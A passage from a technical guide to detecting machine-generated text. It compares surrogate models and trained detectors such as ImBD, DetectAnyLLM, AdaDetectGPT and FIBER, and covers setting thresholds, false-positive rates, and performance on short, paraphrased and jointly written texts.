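| Surrogate | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Average of five |
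|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J and GPT-Neo, no estimation | 0.949 | 0.900 | 0.947 | 0.807 | 0.906 |
| Babbage | 0.976 | 0.897 | 0.970 | 0.808 | 0.919 |
| Davinci | 0.976 | 0.913 | 0.974 | 0.860 | 0.937 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.977 | 0.941 | 0.969 | 0.924 | 0.954 |
| GPT-4 | 0.974 | 0.965 | 0.982 | 0.895 | 0.955 |

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 improved most over the open pair on text from GPT-4 and Gemini, where the open pair was weakest. They improved on text from other companies' models as well as OpenAI's, so similarity to their own style can't fully explain the gain. The gain also depended on the kind of text. On news written by GPT-4, GPT-3.5 scored 0.904 and the open pair 0.907, while on stories GPT-3.5 scored 0.996 and the open pair 0.961.

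Bao and colleagues recommend Babbage when the false positive rate must be very low, because it detected the most machine-generated text at rates below 0.1%. But their pooled test set has only 450 human texts, and 0.1% of 450 is less than one text, so the comparison at such rates depends on a handful of the highest-scoring human passages.

The GPT-4 results also varied with the wording of a prompt that the researchers placed before the passage, so that wording is worth recording with the other settings. Processing three datasets took 462 seconds, compared with 1,911 seconds for DNA-GPT with GPT-3.5, and cost about a tenth as much.

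The main obstacle to using Glimpse is getting token probabilities for text that the user submits. In 2024, OpenAI's models provided these through a completion interface on Microsoft's Azure service, which could return a passage with its token probabilities without generating new text. Some companies had no completion interface, and the probabilities for tokens that a chatbot generates in its reply can't be used instead. The 2024 experiments don't show whether any service still returns the probabilities Glimpse requires in December 2026. A user can check by submitting a short passage, requesting zero new tokens, and confirming that the reply contains a log-probability for every token of the passage and for several alternatives at each position.

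### Training the scoring model to imitate machine style

Another option is to keep an open surrogate and train it on labelled texts. *Imitate Before Detect* (2024) introduced ImBD, a detector that keeps Fast-DetectGPT's score but first trains the scoring model to prefer machine-style text. The training data are 500 pairs, each containing a human-written passage and a machine-polished version of it.

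The training method is direct preference optimization, which developers also use to make chatbots favour better answers over worse ones. For ImBD, the machine version $x_m$ takes the place of the better answer and the human version $x_h$ that of the worse one. *DetectAnyLLM* gives the objective as

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\log s\!\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(x_m)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_m)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(x_h)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_h)}\right)\right], \qquad s(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}},$$

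where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before training and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective holds the model to that copy. Before training, both ratios are 1, so both logarithms are 0 and $s$ is 0.5. Suppose that training raises the log-probability of the machine version by 2 and lowers that of the human version by 1. With $\beta$ at 1, $s$ rises to 0.95.

On news passages that ChatGPT had rewritten, polished, expanded or generated from scratch, the difference was large:

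| Detector | Rewritten | Polished | Expanded | Generated | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.268 | 0.731 | 0.780 | 0.991 | 0.693 |
| ImBD | 0.865 | 0.985 | 0.990 | 1.000 | 0.960 |

Fast-DetectGPT was already nearly perfect on generated text, so almost all of ImBD's improvement is on revised text. Fast-DetectGPT's score of 0.268 on rewritten passages means that it usually ranked the human original as more machine-like than the rewrite. ImBD was trained only on polished text, but it also did much better than Fast-DetectGPT on rewritten and expanded passages.

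The training objective does not include the sampling discrepancy, so it widens the gap between human and machine scores only indirectly. If training made the scoring model a perfect copy of the source model, including its decoding settings, machine text would average zero, because any model's unaltered output averages zero when that model scores it. Human text is less predictable, so it would score below zero. A threshold chosen for the untrained model would then be useless, even if the new scores separated human and machine text perfectly.

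### Training on the discrepancy itself

*DetectAnyLLM* trains the model on the discrepancy directly. With the same model in both roles, its objective, called direct discrepancy learning, is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\,\left|\mathbf{d}(x_h)\right| + \left|\gamma - \mathbf{d}(x_m)\right|\,\right].$$

Training moves the scores of human passages towards 0 and those of machine passages towards a target $\gamma$, which the paper sets to 100. The objective doesn't use a frozen copy of the original model to limit how far the trained model can change. The paper argues that keeping the model close to its original state makes it learn to imitate the generators in the training data rather than to detect machine text. Removing the copy also cut training time by 30% and memory use by 36%.

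The target of 100 is far above typical machine scores of 3. In tests on polished text, the AUROC was 0.869 with a target of 10, 0.926 with 20, 0.935 with 50, and 0.9259 with each of 100, 500 and 10,000. The last three results are identical because, as long as every machine score stays below $\gamma$, the second term is $\gamma - \mathbf{d}(x_m)$, and changing $\gamma$ adds only a constant, which has no effect on training. With targets this high, the objective just rewards the highest possible machine score. The target of 10 fit the training texts best but did worst on new ones, which suggests overfitting.

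Dividing by the standard deviation also matters more in direct discrepancy learning than in the untrained detector, where it added only 0.002 to the AUROC. Leaving it out of direct discrepancy learning lowered the AUROC on polished text from 0.930 to 0.850. Without the division, training may be able to widen the gap just by scaling up all the log-probabilities.

The paper's benchmark, MIRAGE, has about 93,800 pairs of human and machine texts. The machine texts come from 17 models, 13 of them proprietary. To make these texts harder to detect, the researchers asked the models for a randomly chosen writing style each time. ImBD and DetectAnyLLM used the same training data and scoring model, GPT-Neo 2.7B. The table gives the AUROC in the main test and, in brackets, the share of machine texts detected at a false positive rate of 5%.

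| Detector | Generated | Polished | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.777 (43%) | 0.572 (12%) | 0.546 (10%) |
| ImBD | 0.860 (41%) | 0.789 (27%) | 0.783 (29%) |
| DetectAnyLLM | 0.953 (78%) | 0.930 (78%) | 0.923 (78%) |

DetectAnyLLM performed best on every task by a wide margin. ImBD's improvement on generated text is less useful than its AUROC suggests, because at a 5% false positive rate ImBD detected slightly less of that text than the untrained detector did.

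Training also changed which surrogate worked best. On rewritten text from a second part of the benchmark, DetectAnyLLM scored 0.937 with Qwen2 0.5B (a small model from 2024), 0.916 with GPT-Neo 2.7B and 0.891 with GPT-J. The paper attributes this to Qwen2 being more advanced. Newer models had been poor surrogates without training, so a ranking of untrained surrogates is a poor basis for choosing which one to train.

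### What a trained detector gives up

A training-free detector can't overfit to labelled examples. In January 2026, Zhou and colleagues measured how much such overfitting can matter by training several detectors on text from eight fields, such as law, medicine and news, and testing them first on unseen texts from the same collection. ImBD came second on this test, behind their own new detector and well ahead of Fast-DetectGPT.

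The detectors ranked differently on RAID, a benchmark with different human texts, source models and decoding settings. ImBD fell to 0.771, below the untrained Fast-DetectGPT at 0.862 and Binoculars at 0.875. AdaDetectGPT, which learns only a transformation of the log-probabilities, fell to 0.688.

Their own detector, also trained, scored 0.954 on RAID, so training doesn't have to hurt performance on unfamiliar text. It replaces the log-probability in Fast-DetectGPT's formula with a function learned by a language model. Training maximizes the difference between the average totals for machine and human texts, relative to the spread of those totals. Zhou and colleagues credit the method, but they also report that, in preliminary work, such detectors depended heavily on their training data and did poorly on fields underrepresented in it.

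The trained score is also harder to interpret. After direct discrepancy learning, the model no longer has to predict text, so the score no longer measures how far a passage differs from what a language model would write. The owner of a trained detector has to keep collecting machine-generated text and retraining the detector as new chatbots appear.

### Choosing models on one's own texts

The published rankings change with the source model, the kind of text and whether anyone has trained the surrogate. A school or publisher should therefore compare a few setups on its own material, in these steps:

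1. **Collect human texts** of the kind the detector will face, such as essays for the same assignments. Texts from before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, are the safest. Zhou and colleagues used the same cutoff.
2. **Generate machine texts** for the same tasks with several chatbots that the writers are likely to use. Match the lengths to the human texts, and include polished and rewritten drafts if the rules forbid those.
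3. **Divide the material in two**, keeping all versions of the same text together. Use one part to choose the models and save the other for a final test. Put at least one chatbot and one kind of assignment in the final test only.
4. **Draw up a shortlist.** The GPT-J and GPT-Neo pair is a sensible starting point for English. Add GPT-J alone, the Falcon pair and one or two newer models, and check that each pair shares a vocabulary.
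5. **Score every text with each setup**, using the exact formula so that random draws don't affect the ranking. Calculate the AUROC separately for each chatbot and assignment, and reject a setup that fails badly on any of them, even if its average is high.
6. **Check whether the winner's lead is real.** Redraw the texts at random with replacement 1,000 times, and count how often the leading setup stays ahead of the runner-up. If it loses many of the redraws, choose the cheaper of the two.
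7. **Consider training** only if the best untrained setup isn't good enough. Train on the first part of the material, and keep the trained model only if it also wins on the chatbot and assignment that it has never seen.
8. **Run the chosen setup once on the saved texts** and report that result.

The saved texts matter because choosing the setup with the highest score overstates its accuracy. With 150 human and 150 machine texts, an AUROC of 0.90 has a standard error of about 0.018. If ten setups were equally good and their errors independent, the highest score would overstate the AUROC by almost 0.03. The overstatement is smaller in practice because all ten setups score the same texts, but it can still exceed the difference between two good surrogates.

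## Setting the threshold and stating the error rates

A setup can have the highest AUROC in a comparison and still be unusable, because a school or publisher runs it at one threshold. For example, two detectors could each have an AUROC of 0.95. Detector A scores 90% of machine texts above every human text and scores the other 10% no differently from human texts. Detector B scores 5% of human texts above every machine text and the other 95% below every machine text.

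| Detector | AUROC | Machine texts caught at 1% false positives | At 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 90% | 90.5% |
| B | 0.95 | 0% | 100% |

A school that tolerates one false flag in 100 could use A but would catch nothing with B.

Bao and colleagues report that Fast-DetectGPT had an AUROC of 0.992 on stories by ChatGPT, and that it detected 87% of the machine-generated stories at a false positive rate of 1% and 98% at a false positive rate of 10%. It detected 89% of GPT-4 stories at a false positive rate just under 10%. In their introduction, they give a lower detection rate for ChatGPT, 80% at a false positive rate of 1%, but don't name the kind of text.

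Stories were the easiest material in these tests. If human and machine scores follow normal curves of equal width, the AUROC fixes the detection rate at every false positive rate:

$$\text{detection rate} = \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC}) - z\right),$$

where $z$ is 2.33 for a false positive rate of 1% and 1.28 for 10%. The published rates are in brackets.

| Text | AUROC | Caught at 1% | Caught at 10% |
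|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT stories | 0.992 | 85% (87%) | 98% (98%) |
| GPT-4 stories | 0.961 | 57% | 89% (89%) |
| ChatGPT biomedical answers | 0.902 | 31% | 71% |

The formula fits the three published rates well, so the other figures are probably close to correct. Even a detector with an AUROC of 0.90 may miss two out of three machine-generated texts at a strict threshold.

The 1% false-positive rate is uncertain because the test had only 150 human stories, and 1% of 150 is one or two texts. With one false flag in 150, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02% to 3.7%. The threshold also came from the same stories used to measure the detection rate, which tends to make the result look better than it is.

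### Taking the threshold from human texts

The false positive rate depends only on how human texts score, so setting a threshold requires no machine texts. It requires human texts of the kind the detector will judge: the same assignments, similar lengths and similar writers. The user scores all $m$ of them with the chosen models and then ranks each new passage against them:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of human texts that score higher}}{1 + m}.$$

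To aim for a false positive rate of $\alpha$, the user flags the passage if $p \le \alpha$. With 499 human texts and a target of 1%, the user flags it if at most four of those texts score higher.

If a person wrote the new passage under the same conditions, it is equally likely to take any of the 500 places in the ranking, so its chance of landing in the top five is 5 in 500, or 1%. This holds even if the scores don't follow a normal curve or the language model predicts human writing poorly, as long as the new passage resembles the collected ones.

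With $m$ human texts, the smallest possible $p$ is $1/(1+m)$, so a target false positive rate of 1% requires at least 99 texts and a target of 0.01% requires at least 9,999. The minimum is a poor choice because the 1% is an average over all the collections the user might have gathered, and the rate for any one collection can be higher. With 99 texts, the threshold is the highest score among them, and there is a 14% chance that the true rate exceeds 2%. With 999 texts, that chance drops to about 0.5%.

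The user should set the threshold on human texts that were not used to choose the models, and can then check the result on a further set. If the detector flags none of 300 new human texts, the user can be 95% confident that its false positive rate is below 1%. Ten essays by one student provide less evidence than ten by different students, because one person's habits recur from essay to essay.

The overall false positive rate can also be much lower than the rate for one kind of text. If a quarter of the human-written texts are lab reports, a detector that flags 4% of those and no other human-written text has an overall false positive rate of 1%. The user should therefore measure the false positive rate separately for each kind of text and group of writers, including non-native speakers.

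### How many flags are right

The chance that a flagged text is machine-written depends partly on how many of the checked texts are machine-written, so even a correct false positive rate isn't enough to calculate it. Suppose a school checks 1,000 texts with a detector that performs as Fast-DetectGPT did on the ChatGPT stories.

| Machine texts in 1,000 | False positive rate | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
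|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 87 | 9 | 91% |
| 10 | 1% | 8.7 | 9.9 | 47% |
| 100 | 10% | 98 | 90 | 52% |
| 10 | 10% | 9.8 | 99 | 9% |

With 100 machine texts and the strict threshold, about one in 11 flagged texts is human-written. With only ten machine texts and the same detector and threshold, false flags slightly outnumber true ones. With 100 machine texts, relaxing the threshold catches 11 more of them but wrongly flags 81 more human texts.

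If $\pi$ is the share of machine texts, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false positive rate, the share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}.$$

A detector produces equal numbers of true and false flags, on average, when the share of machine-generated passages is $\pi = f/(f+d)$. This is 1.1% for a detection rate $d$ of 87% and a false positive rate $f$ of 1%. A school rarely knows $\pi$, so it should calculate the expected numbers of true and false flags for a low and a high guess, and do the same for $f$. If the false positive rate were actually 3.7%, the nine false flags in the first row would become 33.

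A student's risk of being falsely flagged also grows with each essay they submit. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of human-written essays and its errors are independent, a student who writes 20 essays has an 18% chance of at least one false flag. In practice, false flags probably cluster on students whose style the detector misclassifies.

### AdaDetectGPT: a limit on missed machine texts

A formula for the threshold would save the work of collecting hundreds of human texts. Zhou and colleagues derived one for AdaDetectGPT in 2025, but it limits the share of machine texts the detector misses, not the share of human texts it flags.

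AdaDetectGPT passes every log-probability through a function $w$ before comparing the passage with its alternatives. With a single model $p_\theta$ for sampling and scoring, the score is

$$T_w(x) = \frac{\sum_j \left[w\!\left(\log p_\theta(x_j \mid x_{<j})\right) - \tilde{\mu}_j^{w}\right]}{\sqrt{\sum_j \left(\tilde{\sigma}_j^{w}\right)^2}},$$

where $\tilde{\mu}_j^{w}$ and $\tilde{\sigma}_j^{w}$ are the mean and standard deviation of $w$ over the tokens the model might have put at position $j$. Setting $w(z) = z$ gives Fast-DetectGPT.

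Another choice is a function that returns 1 for any token with a probability above 0.4 and 0 for the rest. In the colour language, only "red" gets a 1, with probabilities of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.9 at the three positions. Passages sampled from the model would contain 2.1 reds on average, with a variance of 0.55. "Red red red" has three and scores 1.21, while "green green red" has one and scores −1.48. Fast-DetectGPT's scores for the same passages, 0.91 and −0.59, are closer together.

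Zhou and colleagues learn $w$ from examples. They build it as a weighted sum of B-splines, which are smooth bumps that each cover a stretch of the log-probability scale. They choose the weights that put the average score of machine texts furthest above that of human texts, relative to the spread within each group. These weights solve a system of linear equations, so training usually takes less than a minute. In theory, training needs only human texts, because the machine side can be calculated from the model's probabilities, but the researchers also had a model rewrite the human texts, which simplified the calculation.

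The threshold comes from the martingale central limit theorem. Under the ordinary central limit theorem, a sum of many independent terms is approximately normal, but tokens aren't independent, since each depends on the words before it. The martingale version requires only that each term average zero given everything before it, like the next bet in a fair game. With unaltered sampling, the terms in the numerator meet this condition, as they do for Fast-DetectGPT, so $T_w$ approaches a standard normal distribution in long passages.

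The share of machine texts that score below a threshold $c$ then approaches $\Phi(c)$. To miss at most 5% of them, the detector flags everything that scores above −1.64.

That limit is easy to meet on its own, since a detector that flags every text misses no machine-generated text. With $w(z) = z$, human text that resembles the model's training data also has an average score of about zero. If its scores had the same spread as those of machine-generated text, a threshold of −1.64 would flag 95% of it. The threshold is useful only if the learned function gives human text scores well below zero.

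Zhou and colleagues do prove a minimum for the share of human texts that the detector clears. For long passages, it is at least

$$\min\left\{\alpha + \phi(z_\alpha)\,T^{*},\; 1-\alpha\right\},$$

where $\alpha$ is the permitted share of missed machine texts, $z_\alpha$ the matching threshold and $\phi$ the height of the normal curve. $T^{*}$ measures how far human text falls below the model's own choices, in standard deviations. Because $T^{*}$ doesn't involve $\alpha$, a single function $w$ gives the best bound at every threshold, which makes the bound a good training target. It is a weak promise, though. With $\alpha$ at 5% and $T^{*}$ at 3, it guarantees that the detector clears 36% of human texts, while the normal approximation behind it suggests about 91%.

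A further theorem shows only that, as the number of training texts grows, the false positive rate approaches that of the best function $w$ of the same form. That best rate could be 2% or 40%, depending on the texts.

The limit on missed texts assumes that the detector has the source model's probabilities, that the model sampled from them unaltered and that the passage is long. Its error shrinks in proportion to $\log L/\sqrt{L}$ for a passage of $L$ tokens, which is 0.37 at 200 tokens and 0.22 at 1,000. An unknown constant multiplies these values, and a second error term depends on how steady the variance is. The theorem therefore can't guarantee a 5% miss rate for an ordinary essay. The paper's simulations are better evidence that the approximation works, because the miss rate stayed close to the chosen level. The guarantee doesn't hold with a surrogate model or changed sampling settings,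 although settings that favour likely tokens raise machine scores and so make the limit conservative.

In their paper's summary, Zhou and colleagues report white-box improvements of 12.5% to 37%. These are shares of the remaining gap to a perfect score, so they look larger than the gains in AUROC. The 37% improvement, on stories by GPT-2, was a rise in AUROC from 0.897 to 0.935. Averaged over five open models, AUROC rose by 0.037 on news, 0.029 on Wikipedia text and 0.035 on stories.

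The gains almost disappeared on text from commercial chatbots. The next table gives average AUROC on news, stories, reviews and essays. Fast-DetectGPT and AdaDetectGPT used Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model from 2024, and its instruction-tuned version as surrogate models.

| Source model | Fast-DetectGPT | AdaDetectGPT | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.957 | 0.959 | 0.955 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.944 | 0.948 | 0.944 |
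| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.936 | 0.938 | 0.939 |

On reviews, AdaDetectGPT did slightly worse than Fast-DetectGPT for all three chatbots. It also did much worse on the RAID benchmark, so there is little reason to prefer it when the source model is unknown.

### A limit on false positives

In January 2026, Zhou and colleagues addressed the error of flagging a person's writing as machine-generated. Their detector keeps the form of $T_w$ but replaces $w$ with the output of a fine-tuned language model. That output can depend on the token itself and on all the text before it, so it can differ between two equally likely tokens, which no function of the log-probability alone can do.

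The martingale theorem can't set a threshold for false positives, because people don't draw their words from the model's probabilities. Zhou and colleagues instead use the ranking formula for $p$, with human texts from eight categories: academia, finance, government, general knowledge, legislation, medicine, news and user reviews. Scores differ considerably between categories, so the user names the passage's category. If the user doesn't know it, the program calculates $p$ for all eight and reports the largest.

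The table shows how the detector performed at three target rates, first on new texts from the eight categories and then on 2,000 human and 2,000 GPT-4 texts from RAID.

| Target rate | False positives, range over categories | False positives, average | Caught, average | False positives on RAID | Caught on RAID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0–2.7% | 0.9% | 92% | 0.7% | 45% |
| 5% | 0.7–6.7% | 4.1% | 97% | 5.0% | 78% |
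| 10% | 5.3–11.3% | 8.3% | 98% | 12.7% | 91% |

The detector kept close to its targets on its own categories. The highest rate at the 1% target, 2.7% on news, could be due to chance. All the rates are multiples of 1/150, so each category apparently had 150 human texts, and 2.7% is four of them. With eight categories, chance alone would produce a rate that high in at least one about 40% of the time.

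Chance doesn't explain the 12.7% on RAID, because a true rate of 10% would almost never produce it with 2,000 human texts. The guarantee doesn't apply to RAID because its texts differ from the ones used to set the threshold. The 1% and 5% targets still held there, but the theory doesn't ensure that they will on other texts.

The guarantee also doesn't cover the share of machine-written texts that the detector catches. At the 1% target, that share fell from 92% to 45% on RAID. If 100 of 1,000 texts were machine-written, the detector would catch 45 of them, miss 55, and wrongly flag about six human-written texts.

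None of the eight categories consists of student essays, which is a more basic problem for a teacher. Reporting the largest $p$ is safe for a text from one of the eight categories, but an essay may score differently from all of them. The guarantee also assumes that people still write as they did before November 2022, because all the human texts date from before then.

The researchers host the detector on a public website, where the default target for the false-positive rate is 5%. At that setting, a school could expect about 100 false flags among 2,000 essays its students wrote themselves. Users can lower the target to 1%. A reported $p$ of 0.03 means that about 3% of comparable human texts score at least as high, not that there is a 3% chance that a human wrote the passage.

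The published version of Fast-DetectGPT leaves the threshold to the user, so it doesn't control false positives, an objection Zhou and colleagues raise. But the ranking formula works with any score. A school with a few hundred essays of its own can apply the formula to Fast-DetectGPT's scores, and the guarantee will fit its students better than one based on legislation and product reviews.

### FIBER: turning the score into a probability

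A threshold treats a passage that barely crosses it like one that clears it by a wide margin. *FIBER* (November 2026) instead estimates the probability that a machine wrote the passage. It combines three kinds of evidence by adding their logarithms:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{machine})}{P(\text{human})} = \log \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} + \log \frac{g_1(s)}{g_0(s)} + \log \frac{h_1(D)}{h_0(D)}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of machine texts among earlier labelled examples, $s$ is the passage's Fast-DetectGPT score and $D$ is the list of yes-or-no verdicts from 13 other detectors. $g_1$ and $g_0$ are normal curves fitted to the scores of machine and human texts respectively, and $h_1$ and $h_0$ give the probability of $D$ for each kind of text.

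Suppose machine scores average 3 and human scores average 0, both with a standard deviation of 1. A score of 2 is 4.5 times as likely for a machine text as for a human one. If the list of verdicts is three times as likely for a machine text, the score and verdicts together are about 13 times as likely for a machine text. The probability of a machine author is then 93% if $\pi$ is one half, but only 12% if $\pi$ is 1%. Half of the texts in FIBER's benchmark are machine-written, so a school would have to replace that value of $\pi$ with its own estimate before using the result.

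Multiplying 13 separate verdicts would overstate the evidence, because a text that fools one detector often fools others. FIBER allows for this with item response theory, which psychologists developed for analysing exams. The detectors take the role of students and the texts that of questions. In the simplest version, the chance that detector $k$ judges text $i$ correctly is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_i (u_k - b_i)}},$$

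where $u_k$ is the detector's ability, $b_i$ the text's difficulty and $a_i$ how sharply the text separates good detectors from bad ones. A detector with an ability of 1 is right 73% of the time on a text of difficulty 0 and 27% of the time on one of difficulty 2, if $a_i$ is 1. FIBER uses several numbers for each quantity. It can't measure a new text's difficulty without knowing who wrote it, so it averages over 2,000 simulated difficulty profiles for each kind of author.

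The main test used 32,000 texts, half written by people and half by four models: ChatGPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The false positive rates below are calculated from the published precision and recall. Weighted voting, a simpler way to combine the detectors, gives each one a fixed weight.

| Method | AUROC | Machine texts caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.600 | 30% | 13% |
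| FIBER | 0.664 | 54% | 30% |
| Weighted voting | – | 26% | 7% |

The other detectors add information, since AUROC rose on all four kinds of text, most on scientific papers, from 0.681 to 0.823. However, much of the increase in machine-written texts caught comes from flagging more texts overall. In a set of 1,000 texts, 100 of them machine-written, FIBER at its operating point would correctly flag 54 and wrongly flag about 270 of the 900 human-written ones. Neither FIBER nor Fast-DetectGPT is reliable enough to support an accusation on such texts.

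The combination can also perform worse than Fast-DetectGPT alone. When the researchers fitted FIBER to the 32,000 texts and tested it on the older ChatGPT and GPT-4 passages from Bao and colleagues' study, it had an AUROC of 0.889, compared with 0.922 for Fast-DetectGPT. A variant called FIBER-Stream, which re-estimates the two score curves from the new, unlabelled texts, reached 0.911. The researchers chose the thresholds for this test after seeing the correct answers, so the accuracy figures they report for it are optimistic.

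FIBER calculates its probabilities as if the Fast-DetectGPT score and the other verdicts were independent once the kind of author is known. They can't be fully independent, because the 13 verdicts include those from Binoculars, the likelihood test and entropy, which use much the same quantities. Counting related evidence twice pushes probabilities towards 0 or 1, and FIBER's developers warn that theirs may not be fully calibrated. A user can check the calibration on labelled texts, where roughly 80% of the passages given a probability of about 80% should be machine-written.

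## Checking the detector on short, edited, non-English and recent text

A threshold and its error rates apply only to passages like the ones used to measure them. A school that sets its threshold on 300-word English essays may later use it on a 60-word answer, a draft that a chatbot has polished, or the work of a student still learning English. Any of these changes, or the release of a new chatbot, can shift the scores of human texts, machine texts or both.

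### Short passages

If the average gain per token is constant, the Fast-DetectGPT score grows with the square root of the passage's length, so a passage has to be four times as long to score twice as high. In the next table, we assume that machine passages of 200 tokens score 3 on average, that human passages score 0 on average at every length, and that the scores of both kinds have a spread of 1.

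| Tokens | Average machine score | AUROC | Caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.1 | 0.77 | 10% |
| 50 | 1.5 | 0.86 | 20% |
| 100 | 2.1 | 0.93 | 42% |
| 200 | 3.0 | 0.98 | 75% |
| 400 | 4.2 | 0.999 | 97% |

A detector that catches three in four machine-generated texts of 200 tokens would catch one in five at 50 tokens, and one in ten if the passage is a single long sentence.

Published tests show an effect in the same direction. Bao and colleagues cut ChatGPT and GPT-4 stories to a range of lengths, and Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC rose steadily with the number of words for both models. On GPT-4 text, however, the trained classifiers did worse as passages got longer, and DetectGPT improved at first but declined beyond 90 words.

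Xu and colleagues cut GPT-4 Turbo news articles to 30, 50, 120, 150 and 160 words. Most detectors improved with length, but Lastde++ had a clear lead only above 120 words. It looks for patterns across many neighbouring tokens, so a short passage gives it little data. Xu and colleagues had adapted it for this test by reducing its scales from 15 to ten and its bins from eight per token to one, so it might do worse on short text with its usual settings.

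Longer passages can increase false positives for some human writers. If a person's writing is slightly more predictable than the model's samples are on average, their average score also grows with the square root of the length. Suppose a group of writers has an average score of 0.5 at 200 tokens. A threshold of 2.33, which gives a false positive rate of 1% for writers who average zero, would flag 3.4% of this group's passages. At 800 tokens, the group's average score would be 1.0 and the detector would flag 9%.

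This may partly explain a result in *WAVEDETECT* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026), which tested detectors on RAID text from 11 models. Fast-DetectGPT had an AUROC of 0.767 and Binoculars had 0.841, but at a false positive rate of 0.1%, Binoculars caught 36% of machine texts and Fast-DetectGPT caught 0.4%. A threshold this strict depends on the highest-scoring human texts. RAID's human texts vary in length, and the Fast-DetectGPT score grows with length while the Binoculars ratio doesn't. The surrogates and the subject matter could also have contributed.

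A user can allow for length by cutting every human text in the collection to the length of the new passage before ranking the passage against them. This needs no new forward passes, because the mean and variance at each position depend only on the tokens before it. Running totals from one pass give the score of every shorter version of a text that starts at the same place. If the new passage is longer than most of the collection, the user should cut the passage instead.

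Very long documents can exceed a model's token limit. *C-HAT-Bench* scores them in 512-token windows that overlap by 256 tokens, then averages the scores. Changing the overlap had little effect on the AUROC. An average over several windows varies less than a single window's score, so the threshold has to come from human texts scored in the same way.

### Paraphrased text

Bao and colleagues ran ChatGPT's passages through an automatic paraphraser, then tested the results using GPT-J for sampling and GPT-Neo 2.7B for scoring. The average AUROC fell from 0.9615 to 0.8669. The last two columns of the table show the estimated effect on the detection rate at a strict threshold, assuming the scores follow normal curves of equal width.

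| ChatGPT text | AUROC, original | AUROC, paraphrased | Caught at 1%, original | Caught at 1%, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 0.991 | 0.965 | 84% | 59% |
| Stories | 0.992 | 0.919 | 85% | 36% |
| Biomedical answers | 0.902 | 0.717 | 31% | 7% |

With a drop of only 0.07 in AUROC on stories, the detector would miss more than half of the texts it used to catch.

After paraphrasing, the average was almost the same with either scoring model, at 0.8715 with GPT-2 and 0.8710 with GPT-J. Paraphrasing lowered the older methods' scores more. The likelihood test fell from 0.936 to 0.808, and DetectGPT from 0.822 to 0.510, which is close to guessing.

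Xu and colleagues repeated the test on several source models with the same paraphraser. In the black-box setting, with text from Llama 13B, OPT-13B and GPT-4 Turbo, the averages were:

| Text | Fast-DetectGPT | Lastde++ |
|---|---|---|
| News | 0.766 → 0.672 | 0.826 → 0.734 |
| Stories | 0.893 → 0.838 | 0.927 → 0.885 |
| Reddit answers | 0.860 → 0.830 | 0.913 → 0.879 |

Paraphrasing reduced the performance of Lastde++ less than that of Fast-DetectGPT on news and stories, and slightly more on Reddit answers. In the white-box setting, it reduced the performance of Lastde++ less on all three kinds of text. Lastde++ still performs better after paraphrasing mainly because it performed better before. The two detectors' drops differed by only 0.003 to 0.021, and each dataset had only 150 pairs of texts.

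The loss was smallest on news in Bao and colleagues' test but largest on news in Xu and colleagues'. Bao and colleagues used two surrogates and text from ChatGPT, while Xu and colleagues used one surrogate and text mostly from untuned models. A user therefore can't assume that a loss measured on one kind of text will apply to another.

### Texts that a person and a machine wrote together

Many texts mix human and machine writing. *C-HAT-Bench* (September 2026) covers such texts in Chinese. It uses six models (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3.7-Plus, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.6) to make more than 240,000 altered versions of 5,000 human texts, each about 1,250 characters long. In some versions, a model replaced part of the text. In others, it lightly polished the wording or rewrote the whole text more freely. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing each type of altered text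 from human texts.

| What the model did | Likelihood | Fast-DetectGPT | Lastde++ | SpecDetect++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued the first 30 tokens | 0.743 | 0.725 | 0.859 | 0.887 |
| Replaced the last 15–35% | 0.651 | 0.637 | 0.707 | 0.749 |
| Replaced 15–35%, in several places | 0.631 | 0.618 | 0.669 | 0.714 |
| Replaced the last 50–75% | 0.715 | 0.671 | 0.798 | 0.828 |
| Replaced 50–75%, in several places | 0.695 | 0.635 | 0.749 | 0.791 |
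| Polished a human text lightly | 0.634 | 0.585 | 0.697 | 0.748 |
| Rewrote a human text freely | 0.629 | 0.525 | 0.683 | 0.749 |

All four detectors did worse on every kind of text written jointly by a human and a model than on plain continuations. When a model had written only the last 15 to 35% of a text, Fast-DetectGPT's accuracy was 54.4% at a false positive rate of 5%. With equal numbers of human and partly machine-written texts, that means it caught about 14% of the partly machine-written ones.

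Human tokens dilute the score. If that were the only effect, Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC would fall from 0.725 on continuations to about 0.56 on texts that are one quarter machine-written. The measured values are higher, at 0.637 and 0.618. The benchmark doesn't isolate the reason. The replaced passages may be easier to detect than ordinary continuations, or the altered texts may differ from the originals in some other way, such as formatting.

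The results on polished text matter most to a school that lets students correct their language with a chatbot, because a flag on a polished essay is then a false positive. If the scores of untouched and lightly polished human texts follow normal curves of equal width, SpecDetect++, with an AUROC of 0.748, would flag about 24% of the polished texts at a threshold that flags 5% of the untouched ones. Fast-DetectGPT, with an AUROC of 0.585, would flag about 9%. If the school forbids polishing, these figures are detection rates, and SpecDetect++ would miss about three quarters of the polished texts.

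Fast-DetectGPT did similarly badly on the revised English texts in the MIRAGE benchmark. ImBD and DetectAnyLLM, which are trained on such text, did considerably better, so they are worth trying when revised text is the main concern.

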